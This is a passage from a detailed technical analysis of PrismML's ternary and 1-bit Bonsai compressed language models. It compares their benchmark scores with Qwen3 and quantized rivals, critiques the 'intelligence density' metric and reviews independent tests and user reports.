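| Ministral3 8B | 68.9 | 53.8 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
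| Olmo 3 7B | 72.0 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 65.7 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 71.5 |

Ternary Bonsai 8B's average benchmark score is 3.8 points lower than that of Qwen3 8B, the model it came from. It retains 95% of the original's average.

About three-quarters of the loss is in knowledge and tool calling, where Bonsai scores 10.4 points lower on MMLU-Redux and 7.1 lower on BFCL. It scores 4.9 points lower on HumanEval+, a difference of eight problems out of 164. Bonsai is slightly ahead on MuSR and IFEval, but the margins are small enough to be due to chance.

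Retention makes the loss look small because both models get most questions right. Qwen3 8B gets 20.7% wrong on average and Bonsai 24.5%, which is 18% more mistakes. On MMLU-Redux, the error rate rises from 17% to 27.4%, an increase of 61%.

The loss of knowledge matches what other groups found when they converted Qwen3 to ternary weights. Users can partly compensate by putting the relevant documents in the prompt. Weaker tool calling is harder to work around, especially for agents, which carry out tasks through a series of calls to other software. As a rough illustration, if each call succeeded independently at the BFCL rate, a task with five calls would succeed 35% of the time with Qwen3 8B and 22% with Bonsai.

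Ternary Bonsai 8B scores higher than the 1-bit version on all six benchmarks, which supports PrismML's description of the gain as "broad rather than concentrated in a single benchmark". The biggest improvements are in tool calling (8.2 points) and knowledge (6.9), where the 1-bit model lost the most. Overall, the ternary model recovers 57% of the points the 1-bit model lost.

### Four more benchmarks

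On its page for the 4B model's MLX file, PrismML says the results cover a full suite of ten benchmarks but lists six, so it seems to have run more tests than it shows.

bopi-bot's summary contains ten for the 1-bit 8B model. Most of the Bonsai scores are one row too low, and the averages appear in the MMLU-Redux row. With both mistakes corrected, the scores match the ones PrismML published elsewhere, and each model's ten scores average exactly to the figure in the misplaced row. The four benchmarks missing from PrismML's tables then come out as follows.

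| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | 1-bit Bonsai 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.3 | 30.0 |
| IFBench (harder instructions to follow) | 27.2 | 19.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 73.5 | 59.8 |

On these four, the 1-bit model retains 75% of the original's average, compared with 89% on the six that PrismML shows. Across all ten, it retains 84%. Its GPQA Diamond score is barely above the 25 expected from random guessing.

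These results are for the 1-bit model, and PrismML's announcement and download pages don't report equivalent results for the ternary model. If the ternary model recovers the same share of the loss on all ten benchmarks as on the six, its retention would be about 93% instead of 95%. That is still good, but the 95% figure probably overstates its retention slightly.

### The claim to second place

Ternary Bonsai 8B still ranks second, behind Qwen3 8B, when the comparison includes seven other 16-bit models that PrismML tested for the 1-bit launch in March. The best of those seven, LFM2 8B, averages 69.6.

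Ternary Bonsai's second place depends on the tool-calling benchmark, BFCL, though, where Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scores only 38.4. Without BFCL, Olmo averages 77.4 and Bonsai 75.8, so Bonsai drops to third, just ahead of RNJ 8B at 75.5. Bonsai stays second if any one of the other five benchmarks is left out instead.

Olmo would need to score 65.9 on BFCL, about what the 1-bit model scores, to match Bonsai overall across the six benchmarks. Among the other five, Olmo and Bonsai are almost tied on knowledge and MuSR, and Olmo is ahead on arithmetic, coding and following instructions.

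Including tool calling is reasonable, since many people want local models for agents. But some of the low scores may come from formatting. A model that chooses the right function can still fail if it writes the call in a form the test program cannot parse. GLM 4 9B scores 81.9 on MMLU-Redux but 21.9 on BFCL, and DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B scores 15.4 on BFCL. PrismML does not explain these results. On this evidence, Bonsai is a better choice than Olmo for tool calling, but Olmo looks at least as good for other uses if there is enough memory for it.

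Chance also affects the scores, because the benchmarks have a limited number of questions. HumanEval+ has so few that a score near 77 has a standard error of about 3 points. The standard error for the average of all six benchmarks is about 0.7 points, by a rough calculation. Bonsai's 3.8-point gap to Qwen3 8B is too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain Olmo's 1.6-point lead when BFCL is excluded.

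PrismML's download page for the 1-bit model lists scores for several rivals that differ from those in the table above. For example, it gives Olmo 37.1 on IFEval instead of 87.1. The page lists the same averages as the table, but only the table's scores produce those averages, so the differing scores on the page are probably copying errors.

### The smaller models lose more

PrismML's results for the 4B model and PrismML's results for the 1.7B model use the same six benchmarks.

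| Model | MMLU-Redux | MuSR | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | BFCL v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 79.8 | 57.4 | 92.1 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Ternary Bonsai 4B | 69.7 | 45.1 | 90.5 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 58.7 | 41.4 | 87.3 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 48.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.8 | 50.1 | 83.1 | 57.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 66.6 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 52.9 | 50.8 | 74.2 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
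| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 66.3 | 45.1 | 63.0 | 34.9 | 49.6 |

The ternary models' retention falls from 95% at 8B to 92% at 4B and 88% at 1.7B. Retention falls faster for the 1-bit models, from 89% to 81% and 75%, so allowing zero as a weight value helps smaller models more. It raises the average benchmark score by 5 points at 8B, 8 at 4B and 9 at 1.7B.

Knowledge and tool-calling scores fall at every size. The 1.7B model loses 20.8 points on BFCL, so it is a poor choice for an agent. Other losses are less consistent. The 4B model loses 12.3 points on MuSR, while the 8B and 1.7B models lose nothing. The 4B model also solves seven more HumanEval+ problems than Qwen3 4B.

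PrismML's claim that all three models outperform most of their 16-bit rivals does not hold at 4B. Ternary Bonsai 4B beats two of its four rivals, Gemma 3 4B (67.9) and Llama 3.2 3B (64.4), but loses to Qwen3 4B and to Ministral3 3B (73.2), which has fewer weights. The 1.7B model beats four of its five 16-bit rivals, but those four have considerably fewer weights, between 0.6 and 1.2 billion.

At around 1.1 GB, the ternary and 1-bit formats perform about equally well. Ternary Bonsai 4B scores 70.7 with a 1.07 GB file, and 1-bit Bonsai 8B scores 70.5 with a 1.16 GB file. The two models run at almost the same speed on an M4 Pro. The ternary model scores higher on knowledge and coding, while the 1-bit model is better at following instructions.

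### How intelligence density works

PrismML combines score and size in a metric it calls intelligence density:

density = −ln(1 − score/100) / size in GB

The score is the benchmark average, so 1 − score/100 is the share of answers the model gets wrong. Ternary Bonsai 8B gets 24.5% wrong, and −ln 0.245 is about 1.41. Dividing this by the model's theoretical size of 1.75 GB gives an intelligence density of 0.803, the value on PrismML's page for the MLX version. The MLX file itself is 2.30 GB, which would give 0.61. Dividing by the GGUF file's size of 2.18 GB gives 0.645, which PrismML lists on the page for that file. Qwen3 8B gets 20.7% wrong, and dividing −ln 0.207, or 1.575, by its size of 16.38 GB gives 0.096.

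Because of the logarithm, the same gain in points counts for more at higher scores. Going from 90 to 95 adds 0.69 to the formula's numerator, while going from 50 to 55 adds 0.11. Halving the number of mistakes always adds 0.69, so going from 50 to 75 counts as much as going from 90 to 95. PrismML argues that this is realistic because gains are usually harder to achieve when accuracy is already high.

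PrismML also points out that the logarithm makes its own models look less impressive. Dividing the score by the size would put 1-bit Bonsai 8B 12.7 times ahead of Qwen3 8B, while PrismML gives the model's lead in intelligence density as 10.6 times. The unrounded densities give a lead of 11.0 times.

PrismML argues more broadly that size is the main factor in where a model can run, so researchers should try to get more capability out of each gigabyte. In PrismML's press release, Hassibi calls intelligence density "a defining metric of next-generation AI." The release describes it as reasoning capability per unit of memory, compute and energy, but the formula includes only size, not compute or energy. PrismML still features the metric on its home page, *Concentrating intelligence*.

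### Why smaller models nearly always win

The benchmark score has little influence on intelligence density. At its actual file size, Ternary Bonsai 8B has 6.7 times the density of Qwen3 8B. Its file is 7.5 times smaller, and its lower score reduces that advantage by only 11%.

The table is in order of density. For the ternary models, the densities use the actual GGUF files, and the other densities are PrismML's.

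| Model | Size | Average score | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 0.24 GB | 49.6 | 2.83 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 58.5 | 1.91 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 0.57 GB | 62.7 | 1.74 |
| Ternary Bonsai 4B | 1.07 GB | 70.7 | 1.15 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.15 GB | 70.5 | 1.06 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 75.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.19 GB | 48.0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.44 GB | 66.6 | 0.32 |
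| Qwen3 4B | 8.04 GB | 77.1 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38 GB | 79.3 | 0.10 |

Among both the Bonsai and the Qwen3 models, density falls as model size increases. Ternary Bonsai 8B has the best score of the six Bonsai models but the lowest density.

Improving PrismML's conversion method would probably not raise the ternary model's density to that of 1-bit Bonsai 8B. At 2.18 GB, the ternary model would have to score 90 to match it, about 11 points more than the original Qwen3 8B. If it scored as well as Qwen3 8B, its density would be only 0.72, or 0.90 at the theoretical size.

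This is because the formula gives two models the same density only if the error rate shrinks by a constant factor with every added gigabyte. Real models improve much more slowly. Qwen3 8B is nearly 14 times the size of Qwen3 0.6B but still makes 40% as many mistakes. To match the smaller model's density, Qwen3 8B, at 16.38 GB, would have to get only about one answer in 8,000 wrong.

Very small models can therefore have high densities even if they perform badly. A 0.1 GB model with a score of 20 would have a density of 2.2, higher than that of any Ternary Bonsai model. A 1 MB program that guessed randomly on MMLU-Redux and MuSR and scored zero on the other four benchmarks would average about 10 across all six, giving it a density of over 100.

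In a discussion on PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the user Green-Sky objected to the metric's use of "raw" benchmark scores. One possible correction is to subtract the score expected from guessing. The guessing program would then score zero, while Ternary Bonsai 8B would still retain 94% of Qwen3 8B's score, down from 95%.

Intelligence density also depends on the choice of benchmarks. 1-bit Bonsai 8B has a density of 0.79 instead of 1.06 on the ten benchmarks in bopi-bot's summary, so densities from different sets of benchmarks are not comparable.

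The formula also leaves out the KV cache. Including it for a text of 65,536 tokens would reduce Ternary Bonsai 8B's advantage over Qwen3 8B from 6.7 times to about two.

### When the metric is useful

Intelligence density works as a shorthand for comparing two models of similar size or score. For example, Ternary Bonsai 4B and Qwen3 0.6B both take up a little over 1 GB, and Bonsai's density is twice as high because it gets far more answers right, though the sizes and scores already show this advantage.

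The formula is exactly right in one situation, when a buyer fills the available memory with several models, their mistakes are independent, and a checker can always recognize a correct answer. The group then fails only when every model fails, so two models that each get 29.5% wrong would both fail on 8.7% of questions. Multiplying error rates means adding their logarithms, so the model with the highest density makes the best use of each gigabyte. Two models like 1-bit Bonsai 8B would take up 2.3 GB and do much better than one Ternary Bonsai 8B.

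Models compressed from the same original tend to fail on the same questions, and few tasks have a perfect checker. One model can also make several attempts without using more memory for its weights.

Most users have a fixed amount of memory and want the best model that fits. PrismML's chart of score against size is a better tool for this. It marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both smaller and higher-scoring. The table applies the same idea to the results above, counting only the memory for the weights.

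| Memory available for weights | Model with the best average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 GB | 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 49.6 |
| 0.5 GB | Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 58.5 |
| 1 GB | 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 62.7 |
| 2 GB | Ternary Bonsai 4B | 70.7 |
| 4 GB | Ternary Bonsai 8B | 75.5 |
| 10 GB | Qwen3 4B | 77.1 |
| 20 GB | Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |

Someone choosing by intelligence density would pick 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B in every row, even with 20 GB available. Up to 8 GB, the best choice in PrismML's results is always a Bonsai model, but PrismML tested other companies' models only at 16 bits.

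## Independent tests against other compressed models

People who run an 8B model on a laptop usually choose a 4-bit version, so that is what Bonsai would replace. PrismML's comparisons with 16-bit models leave out these 4-bit versions.

When PrismML released 1-bit Bonsai in March 2026, a user called fxwin wrote on the technology forum Hacker News that a comparison with quantized models of similar size would be more meaningful. fxwin was surprised that PrismML had left out "the obvious comparison with a quantized Qwen3". When PrismML later released the ternary models, it again compared them with 16-bit models.

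A 4-bit version loses little. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, tested Qwen3 1.7B in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp. It averaged 58.7 on seven general tests and scored 90.8 on MATH-500, against 58.9 and 91.2 at 16 bits. The exception was the programming test HumanEval, where the score fell from 41.5 to 33.5. PrismML did include compressed rivals when it tested its later 27B models. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* gives averages of 84.99 for a 4-bit version of the original model and 85.07 at 16 bits.

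PrismML's best defence is size. At 4.5 bits per weight, Qwen3 8B takes up about 4.6 GB, more than twice the size of PrismML's 2.18 GB file. Someone with 3 GB to spare can't use a 4-bit 8B model, but could use a 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B, which takes up 2.50 GB. This is a serious alternative, since Qwen3 4B averaged 77.1 at 16 bits in PrismML's own results, and Ternary Bonsai 8B averaged 75.5.

### How the Microsoft researchers tested Bonsai

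Sukthanker and Cameron's *ThinkBit*, from October 2026, presents a compression method and tests it against the ternary and 1-bit Bonsai models at 8B and 1.7B. The tests also include files from Unsloth, a company that publishes ready-made conversions of open models. The paper lists the size of each complete file, including the embeddings and the LM head. By that measure, Unsloth's 2-bit versions of Qwen3 1.7B use 2.8 to 3.6 bits per weight.

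The researchers expanded every file to 16-bit weights and ran them all with the same software, so differences in the scores come from the weights rather than from the programs that normally run them. The general average covers seven tests of common sense, school science, word prediction and knowledge, including MMLU. For multiple-choice questions, the test program checks which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write anything.

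Two of the tests used Qwen3's thinking mode, which PrismML probably had switched off. On MATH-500, each model made four attempts at each of the 500 problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt counted only if the model finished its reasoning and then gave the right answer. The other test used the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder contest for strong American high-school students, with 16 attempts at each problem.

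| File | Size | General average | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | 16.4 GB | 70.7 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 63.4 | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Q3_K_M | 4.12 GB | 69.2 | 71.0 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 95.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, Q2_K | 3.28 GB | 67.2 | 67.4 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.61 GB | 60.4 | 59.2 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 35.2 | 1.0 |
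| Qwen3 4B, Q4_K_M | 2.50 GB | 66.7 | 68.3 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 96.3 | 65.3 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 66.5 | 64.4 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| ThinkBit 8B | 2.08 GB | 65.8 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 47.0 | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.16 GB | 62.0 | 57.8 | 77.8 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 12.6 |

The independent results support PrismML's own results on tasks with short answers. Ternary Bonsai 8B retains 94% of the original model's average score on general benchmarks. On MMLU, it keeps 82% of the original's margin over random guessing, the same share as in PrismML's MMLU-Redux results.

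Bonsai loses much more accuracy on long reasoning. The 16-bit model gets 3.1% of its MATH-500 attempts wrong, while Bonsai gets 16.3% wrong, about five times as many. On AIME, Bonsai's score is a third of the 16-bit model's.

Thinking also seems to help a compressed model less. Qwen3 8B scored 12.5 points higher on MATH-500 in the Microsoft tests than in bopi-bot's summary, which used tests with thinking disabled, while 1-bit Bonsai 8B scored only 5.8 points higher. These gains are approximate because the two sets of tests used different settings.

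### Bonsai against files of similar size

UD-IQ2_XXS is the ready-made conversion of Qwen3 8B closest in size to Bonsai. Bonsai does far better on every test, although its file is smaller. This is the strongest evidence in the study for PrismML's method.

Q2_K, which is 50% larger than Bonsai, performs much better than UD-IQ2_XXS. It beats Bonsai by 7.4 points on MATH-500, 21 on AIME and 3 on MMLU, is level with it on GSM8K, and trails it by 5.5 on HumanEval. Another Unsloth file, UD-IQ2_M, scores 92.0 on MATH-500 at 3.11 GB. Ordinary quantization of this model therefore works down to about 3.1 GB, but performance has collapsed by the time the file is down to 2.6 GB. Bonsai is well below that size, at 2.18 GB.

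Sukthanker and Cameron did not test Qwen3 8B in a 4-bit format. Their nearest file, Q3_K_M, averages 4.0 bits per weight despite its name, because some parts use more than three bits. It loses 2 points on MMLU, 1 on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME. A 4-bit version should do at least as well, but both files would take up more space than Bonsai.

The 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B scores higher than Bonsai on all six measures, though its file is 15% larger. Its lead is only 0.2 points on the general average, but about 4 points on MMLU, 8 on HumanEval, 13 on MATH-500 and 41 on AIME. Unsloth made the Qwen file and PrismML made the Bonsai file, so these results do not depend on Microsoft's own method.

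Bonsai isn't clearly faster, either. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, PrismML measured both Ternary Bonsai 8B and 4-bit Qwen3 4B at 27 tokens a second. Qwen3 4B does about half as much arithmetic per token, so it should process prompts nearly twice as fast.

The difference in file size also doesn't matter much during long reasoning. The two models' KV caches grow at the same rate, and each is about 4.7 GB at 32,000 tokens. That brings the calculated total to 6.9 GB for Bonsai and 7.2 GB for the 4-bit model, or 5% more.

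The Q4_K_M version of Qwen3 1.7B is 1.11 GB, half the size of Ternary Bonsai 8B, but scores 7 points higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with 90.8. Bonsai does better on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, scoring 64.4 to Qwen's 55.7.

Sukthanker and Cameron did not test Ternary Bonsai 4B, but the same file gives a rough idea of how it would do. At 1.07 GB, it is almost the same size as the 4-bit 1.7B model. It averages 70.7 on PrismML's six benchmarks, while Qwen3 1.7B averages 66.6 at 16 bits, so the Bonsai model probably does better on short answers. It is probably worse at mathematics, because Ternary Bonsai scores 46.4 on MATH-500 at 1.7B and 83.7 at 8B, and a 4B score between those would be below 90.8.

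### Why short-answer tests miss the damage

Three of the files that Sukthanker and Cameron tested have almost the same general average but very different AIME scores. One of them, EfficientQAT, is a Qwen3 8B that they compressed with another group's published method.

| File | Size | General average | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Q4_K_M | 2.50 GB | 66.7 | 96.3 | 65.3 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 66.5 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
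| Qwen3 8B, EfficientQAT | 4.35 GB | 66.5 | 71.9 | 10.3 |

A multiple-choice test of this kind measures one judgement per question. The model passes if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, even slightly. In long reasoning, the model works from its own earlier text, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 99.8% of the time completes 90% of solutions without a mistake, but at 99% per step it completes only 61%. On a test of single steps, the two accuracies would differ by less than one point. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a small loss per step still becomes a larger loss over a long solution.

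Sukthanker and Cameron saw the effect while developing their method. They removed parts of it one at a time and compressed Qwen3 1.7B again. The general average stayed between 53.7 and 54.8 in every version, while MATH-500 fell from 43.0 to as low as 28.4. Judged by the general average alone, the removed parts would have seemed useless.

Compressed models also fail when they repeat themselves or keep going until they reach the token limit without finishing. The 2.61 GB version of Qwen3 8B finished its reasoning in only 40% of attempts at MATH-500, but 89% of the finished attempts were correct. At 1.7B, the 16-bit model finished 99% of its attempts and Unsloth's 2-bit versions finished 47 to 56%.

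A program can limit this kind of failure by stopping the reasoning after a set number of tokens and asking for the answer. This raised the MATH-500 score of the Q2_K version of Qwen3 1.7B from 27.8 to between 40 and 43, depending on the limit. Sukthanker and Cameron do not say how often Bonsai fails to finish, so it is unclear how much Bonsai would benefit.

### ThinkBit's own model

ThinkBit's 8B model is the only one in the study that is close to Bonsai in size and clearly better at long reasoning. It leads by 8.5 points on MATH-500 and 22.5 on AIME, while Bonsai leads by 15.2 on HumanEval and 0.7 on the general average.

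Both formats use a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, but ThinkBit allows more possible values per weight in some layers than in others. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate how much rounding errors in each layer would harm the model's predictions, and give weights in the most sensitive layers eight possible values instead of three. In the 1.7B model, 75% of the weights in the main layers are ternary, 6% have four possible values and 19% have eight.

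A search then chooses the whole numbers for one block of layers at a time, so that errors within the block partly cancel out. Next, the researchers train the scales and then run a round of quantization-aware training in which the whole numbers can change too. In one long run on the 1.7B model, about 6% of them changed. The researchers compare the versions from before and after this round on 313 mathematics problems that are not in MATH-500, and keep the better one.

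For the final models, the researchers also added complete examples of long reasoning to the training text, including solutions that the 16-bit model had written. These made up about 60% of the text. The next table compares Bonsai with ThinkBit before and after this change.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 83.7 | 24.4 | 62.2 |
| ThinkBit 8B, no long reasoning in training | 86.6 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
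| ThinkBit 8B, final | 92.2 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 46.4 | 1.4 | 48.2 |
| ThinkBit 1.7B, no long reasoning in training | 46.7 | 1.0 | 22.6 |
| ThinkBit 1.7B, final | 73.0 | 12.3 | 25.6 |

When trained without the reasoning examples, ThinkBit is only slightly ahead of Bonsai at 8B and level with it at 1.7B. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from its training data rather than from the extra values per weight. The final models also had more training, which may explain part of the lead.

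This is encouraging for ternary models, since PrismML could presumably train on similar text without changing its format. Even adjusting the scales might help. When Sukthanker and Cameron retrained only the scales and normalization weights of their 8B model on the reasoning examples, its AIME score rose from 28.8 to 38.4. The stored whole numbers and the file size stayed the same.

Bonsai's lead on HumanEval is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the models the problems as plain text, without the chat format Qwen3 was trained to expect, and the scores do not match the models' general ability. Qwen3 14B scores 57.3 at 16 bits, below both Qwen3 8B at 63.4 and the 4-bit Qwen3 4B at 70.1. A model may do well on this test partly because it handles the unusual format better. Still, a gap of 15 points is about 25 of the 164 problems. ThinkBit's score also fell by 6 points after it was trained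 on long reasoning, which may have weakened its coding ability.

Sukthanker and Cameron built ThinkBit, so they had an interest in its winning. They designed it for long reasoning, trained it heavily on mathematics, used mathematics problems to choose between versions, and then tested it on mathematics. They removed text that overlapped with the test questions, and the lead over Bonsai on MATH-500 is far too large to be due to chance. But a model made for mathematics should beat a general-purpose one at it. PrismML has not published its training data, so the comparison can only show which finished model does better, not which method is better for the same effort.

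The size comparison also slightly favours ThinkBit, because its 2.08 GB file packs ternary weights tightly. If Bonsai's file stored five ternary digits per byte, it would be 14% smaller than ThinkBit's.

ThinkBit does not yet run at that size. The researchers ran a version on an NVIDIA H100 that uses four bits for each whole number and 16 bits for the embeddings and the LM head. Its weights took up 6.1 GB of memory. They leave to future work the programs that can read the compact weights directly, and plan to release their code when the paper is accepted. Bonsai already runs from its 2.18 GB file on phones and laptops.

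### The 1.7B models

The smaller Bonsai model compares better with ordinary quantization than the 8B model does. The BFCL results cover only the non-live part of that tool-calling benchmark, which excludes multi-turn conversations.

| File | Size | General average | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BFCL | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 16-bit | 3.44 GB | 58.9 | 55.5 | 68.6 | 41.5 | 81.7 | 91.2 |
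| Qwen3 1.7B, Q4_K_M | 1.11 GB | 58.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 33.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Q3_K_M | 0.94 GB | 55.7 | 53.1 | 60.9 | 26.2 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Q2_K | 0.78 GB | 49.2 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| ThinkBit 1.7B | 0.52 GB | 53.8 | 47.0 | 58.7 | 25.6 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 55.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 74.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Q4_K_M | 0.40 GB | 46.5 | 35.0 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
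| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 0.25 GB | 49.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 28.7 |

Ternary Bonsai 1.7B beats the Q2_K file on every test, although that file is 70% larger. On the general average and GSM8K, it is within a point of Q3_K_M, which is twice its size. The ready-made 2-bit formats damage the 1.7B model much more than the 8B one, so PrismML's method has more room to improve on them at the smaller size.

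Qwen3 0.6B at 4 bits is the closest equivalent to the 4-bit Qwen3 4B in the earlier comparison, since it is a smaller, less compressed model. But the result is different here. Bonsai leads by 13.6 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K, and trails only on MATH-500. Among models of about half a gigabyte, Bonsai is the best choice for short answers in these tests.

Bonsai is much worse than the 16-bit model at long reasoning. It solves 46% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 91% for the 16-bit model, and scores 1.4 on AIME, compared with 41.4.

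Compression reduced tool-calling scores less in the Microsoft tests than in PrismML's. The ternary 1.7B model lost 7 points on BFCL, compared with 20.8 in PrismML's tests. The 1-bit model scored almost the same as the ternary one, while in PrismML's tests it was 16 points behind. PrismML used an older version of BFCL and doesn't say which parts it counted. If its score included longer conversations, the models may lose most of their points on those and do fairly well on single calls.

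Bonsai scored higher than the original on HumanEval, which compression alone should not cause. The plain-text format is a likely explanation, because the ternary model scored 5.5 points lower than Qwen3 1.7B on PrismML's HumanEval+ test.

### A test against Qwen3.5

A newer model can be better than an older one of the same size. In April 2026, a developer who goes by ArmanJR ran a quick test of Ternary Bonsai against Qwen3.5, Alibaba's successor to Qwen3.

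Ternary Bonsai 1.7B answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, 12 points more than Qwen3.5 0.8B, and its file was about 5% smaller. The ternary 4B model reached 83.0%, within 2 points of Qwen3.5 4B, at 40% of the size. The ternary 8B model scored about the same as Qwen3.5 4B.

Judging by their sizes, the Qwen3.5 files averaged 5 to 5.5 bits per weight, which is typical of 4-bit formats that keep some parts at higher precision. The test was therefore closer than PrismML's comparison with 16-bit models to the choice users face.

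The results broadly agree with the Microsoft tests of short answers. At around 0.5 GB, the ternary model clearly outperforms a smaller 4-bit model. At 2 GB or more, the two approaches perform about equally well. By ArmanJR's figures, the ternary 8B model has twice the file size of the ternary 4B model but scores only about 2 points higher. The questions may have been too easy to separate the larger models.

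ArmanJR calls Bonsai the clear winner in accuracy per byte, but that measure favours small files, as intelligence density does. The 4B result is more persuasive because the ternary model almost matches Qwen3.5 4B and saves more than 1.5 GB.

### What users reported

The most detailed user reports cover the 1-bit models. These reports are still relevant because PrismML converted both families from Qwen3, but the ternary models should make fewer mistakes.

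Several people on Hacker News saw the models invent facts. When one asked the 8B model about the Harry Potter books, its answer described Sirius Black as the father of James Potter, and James as Harry's uncle and Luna Lovegood's older brother. Another user found that the 1.7B model constantly made things up when a question went beyond its knowledge. A third was pleased with the 8B model and thought it contained a lot of knowledge for a 1.1 GB file. None of them put the same questions to the original Qwen3, and small models often invent facts at 16 bits too.

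Reports about programming were mixed. One user connected the 8B model to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and asked for a web page that estimates π with random numbers. The model got the calculation right, but the page had no way to start it. Another user could not get a working timer app from the model without help from a larger model.

A user called nl ran a more systematic test, with 25 database problems that a model has to solve by calling tools. The 1-bit 8B Bonsai solved eight, Qwen3.5 4B solved seven and a 3B model called Nanbeige4.1 solved nine, so the three were effectively tied. All 17 of Bonsai's failures came from badly formed tool calls, and it never submitted a wrong database query. PrismML's own results also show losses in tool calling.

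Some early complaints were caused by the software used to run the model, not by its weights. Two users got strings of random words in reply to simple prompts. One had built the wrong version of PrismML's llama.cpp fork. After fixing that, the user traced the remaining problem to a bug that rounded a number to zero when the model ran on a CPU. The model worked normally once the bug was fixed, so other reports of gibberish from Bonsai may also be due to software.

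### Factual recall and refusals

MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Recalling a fact without being given options is harder, and neither PrismML nor the Microsoft researchers published a score for Bonsai on a test that requires it.

Results from other compressed models suggest that the loss would be larger. Sukthanker and Cameron tested a version of their own 1.7B model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with no answer options. It scored about half as high as the 16-bit model, even though the training text included questions from TriviaQA's training set. On MMLU, it kept 90% of the 16-bit model's score. If Bonsai behaves similarly, its MMLU score overstates how reliably it recalls names and dates.

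The ternary conversions by Malik and colleagues also did badly on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. After correction for guessing, their 8B model kept 60% of the original's score on ARC-Challenge but 90% on BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. Their 4B model kept 44% on ARC-Challenge and 85% on BoolQ. These models use a different method from Bonsai's, so the figures don't directly apply to Bonsai.

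Neither PrismML nor Microsoft has published measurements of how often Bonsai refuses harmful requests, or how often it refuses harmless ones by mistake. The benchmarks they used would not reveal a change in refusals, because a model could stop refusing altogether without scoring lower on any of them. Whatever refusals Alibaba trained into Qwen3 depend on the weights that PrismML converted. A developer who relies on those refusals would need to test the ternary model directly.

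## From 8 to 27 billion parameters

The largest model in PrismML's April release had 8 billion weights. In the Microsoft tests, this model, Ternary Bonsai 8B, gave good short answers but lost most of the original model's score on the hardest mathematics problems. This left open whether a larger model would lose less performance with ternary weights, and whether it could do longer tasks, such as fixing bugs in a real codebase. PrismML has since released three ternary models with 27 billion weights.

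| Release (2026) | Original model | Smallest download | Retention, by PrismML's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 27B, 14 July | Qwen3.6 27B | 7.17 GB | 94.6% on 15 benchmarks |
| Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, 17 September | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.95 GB | 98.2% on 20 benchmarks |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, 24 November | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.99 GB | 97.4% on 16 benchmarks |

PrismML advertises all three at 5.9 GB. In July that was only the theoretical size, but the two later models come in more tightly packed files that are about that size. The smallest files need PrismML's fork of llama.cpp. For version 2.5, the file that runs in the official llama.cpp is 7.67 GB. The commands on the download page, PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF*, now fetch this file, whereas those for the April 8B model fetch a 16-bit copy.

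### Bonsai 27B

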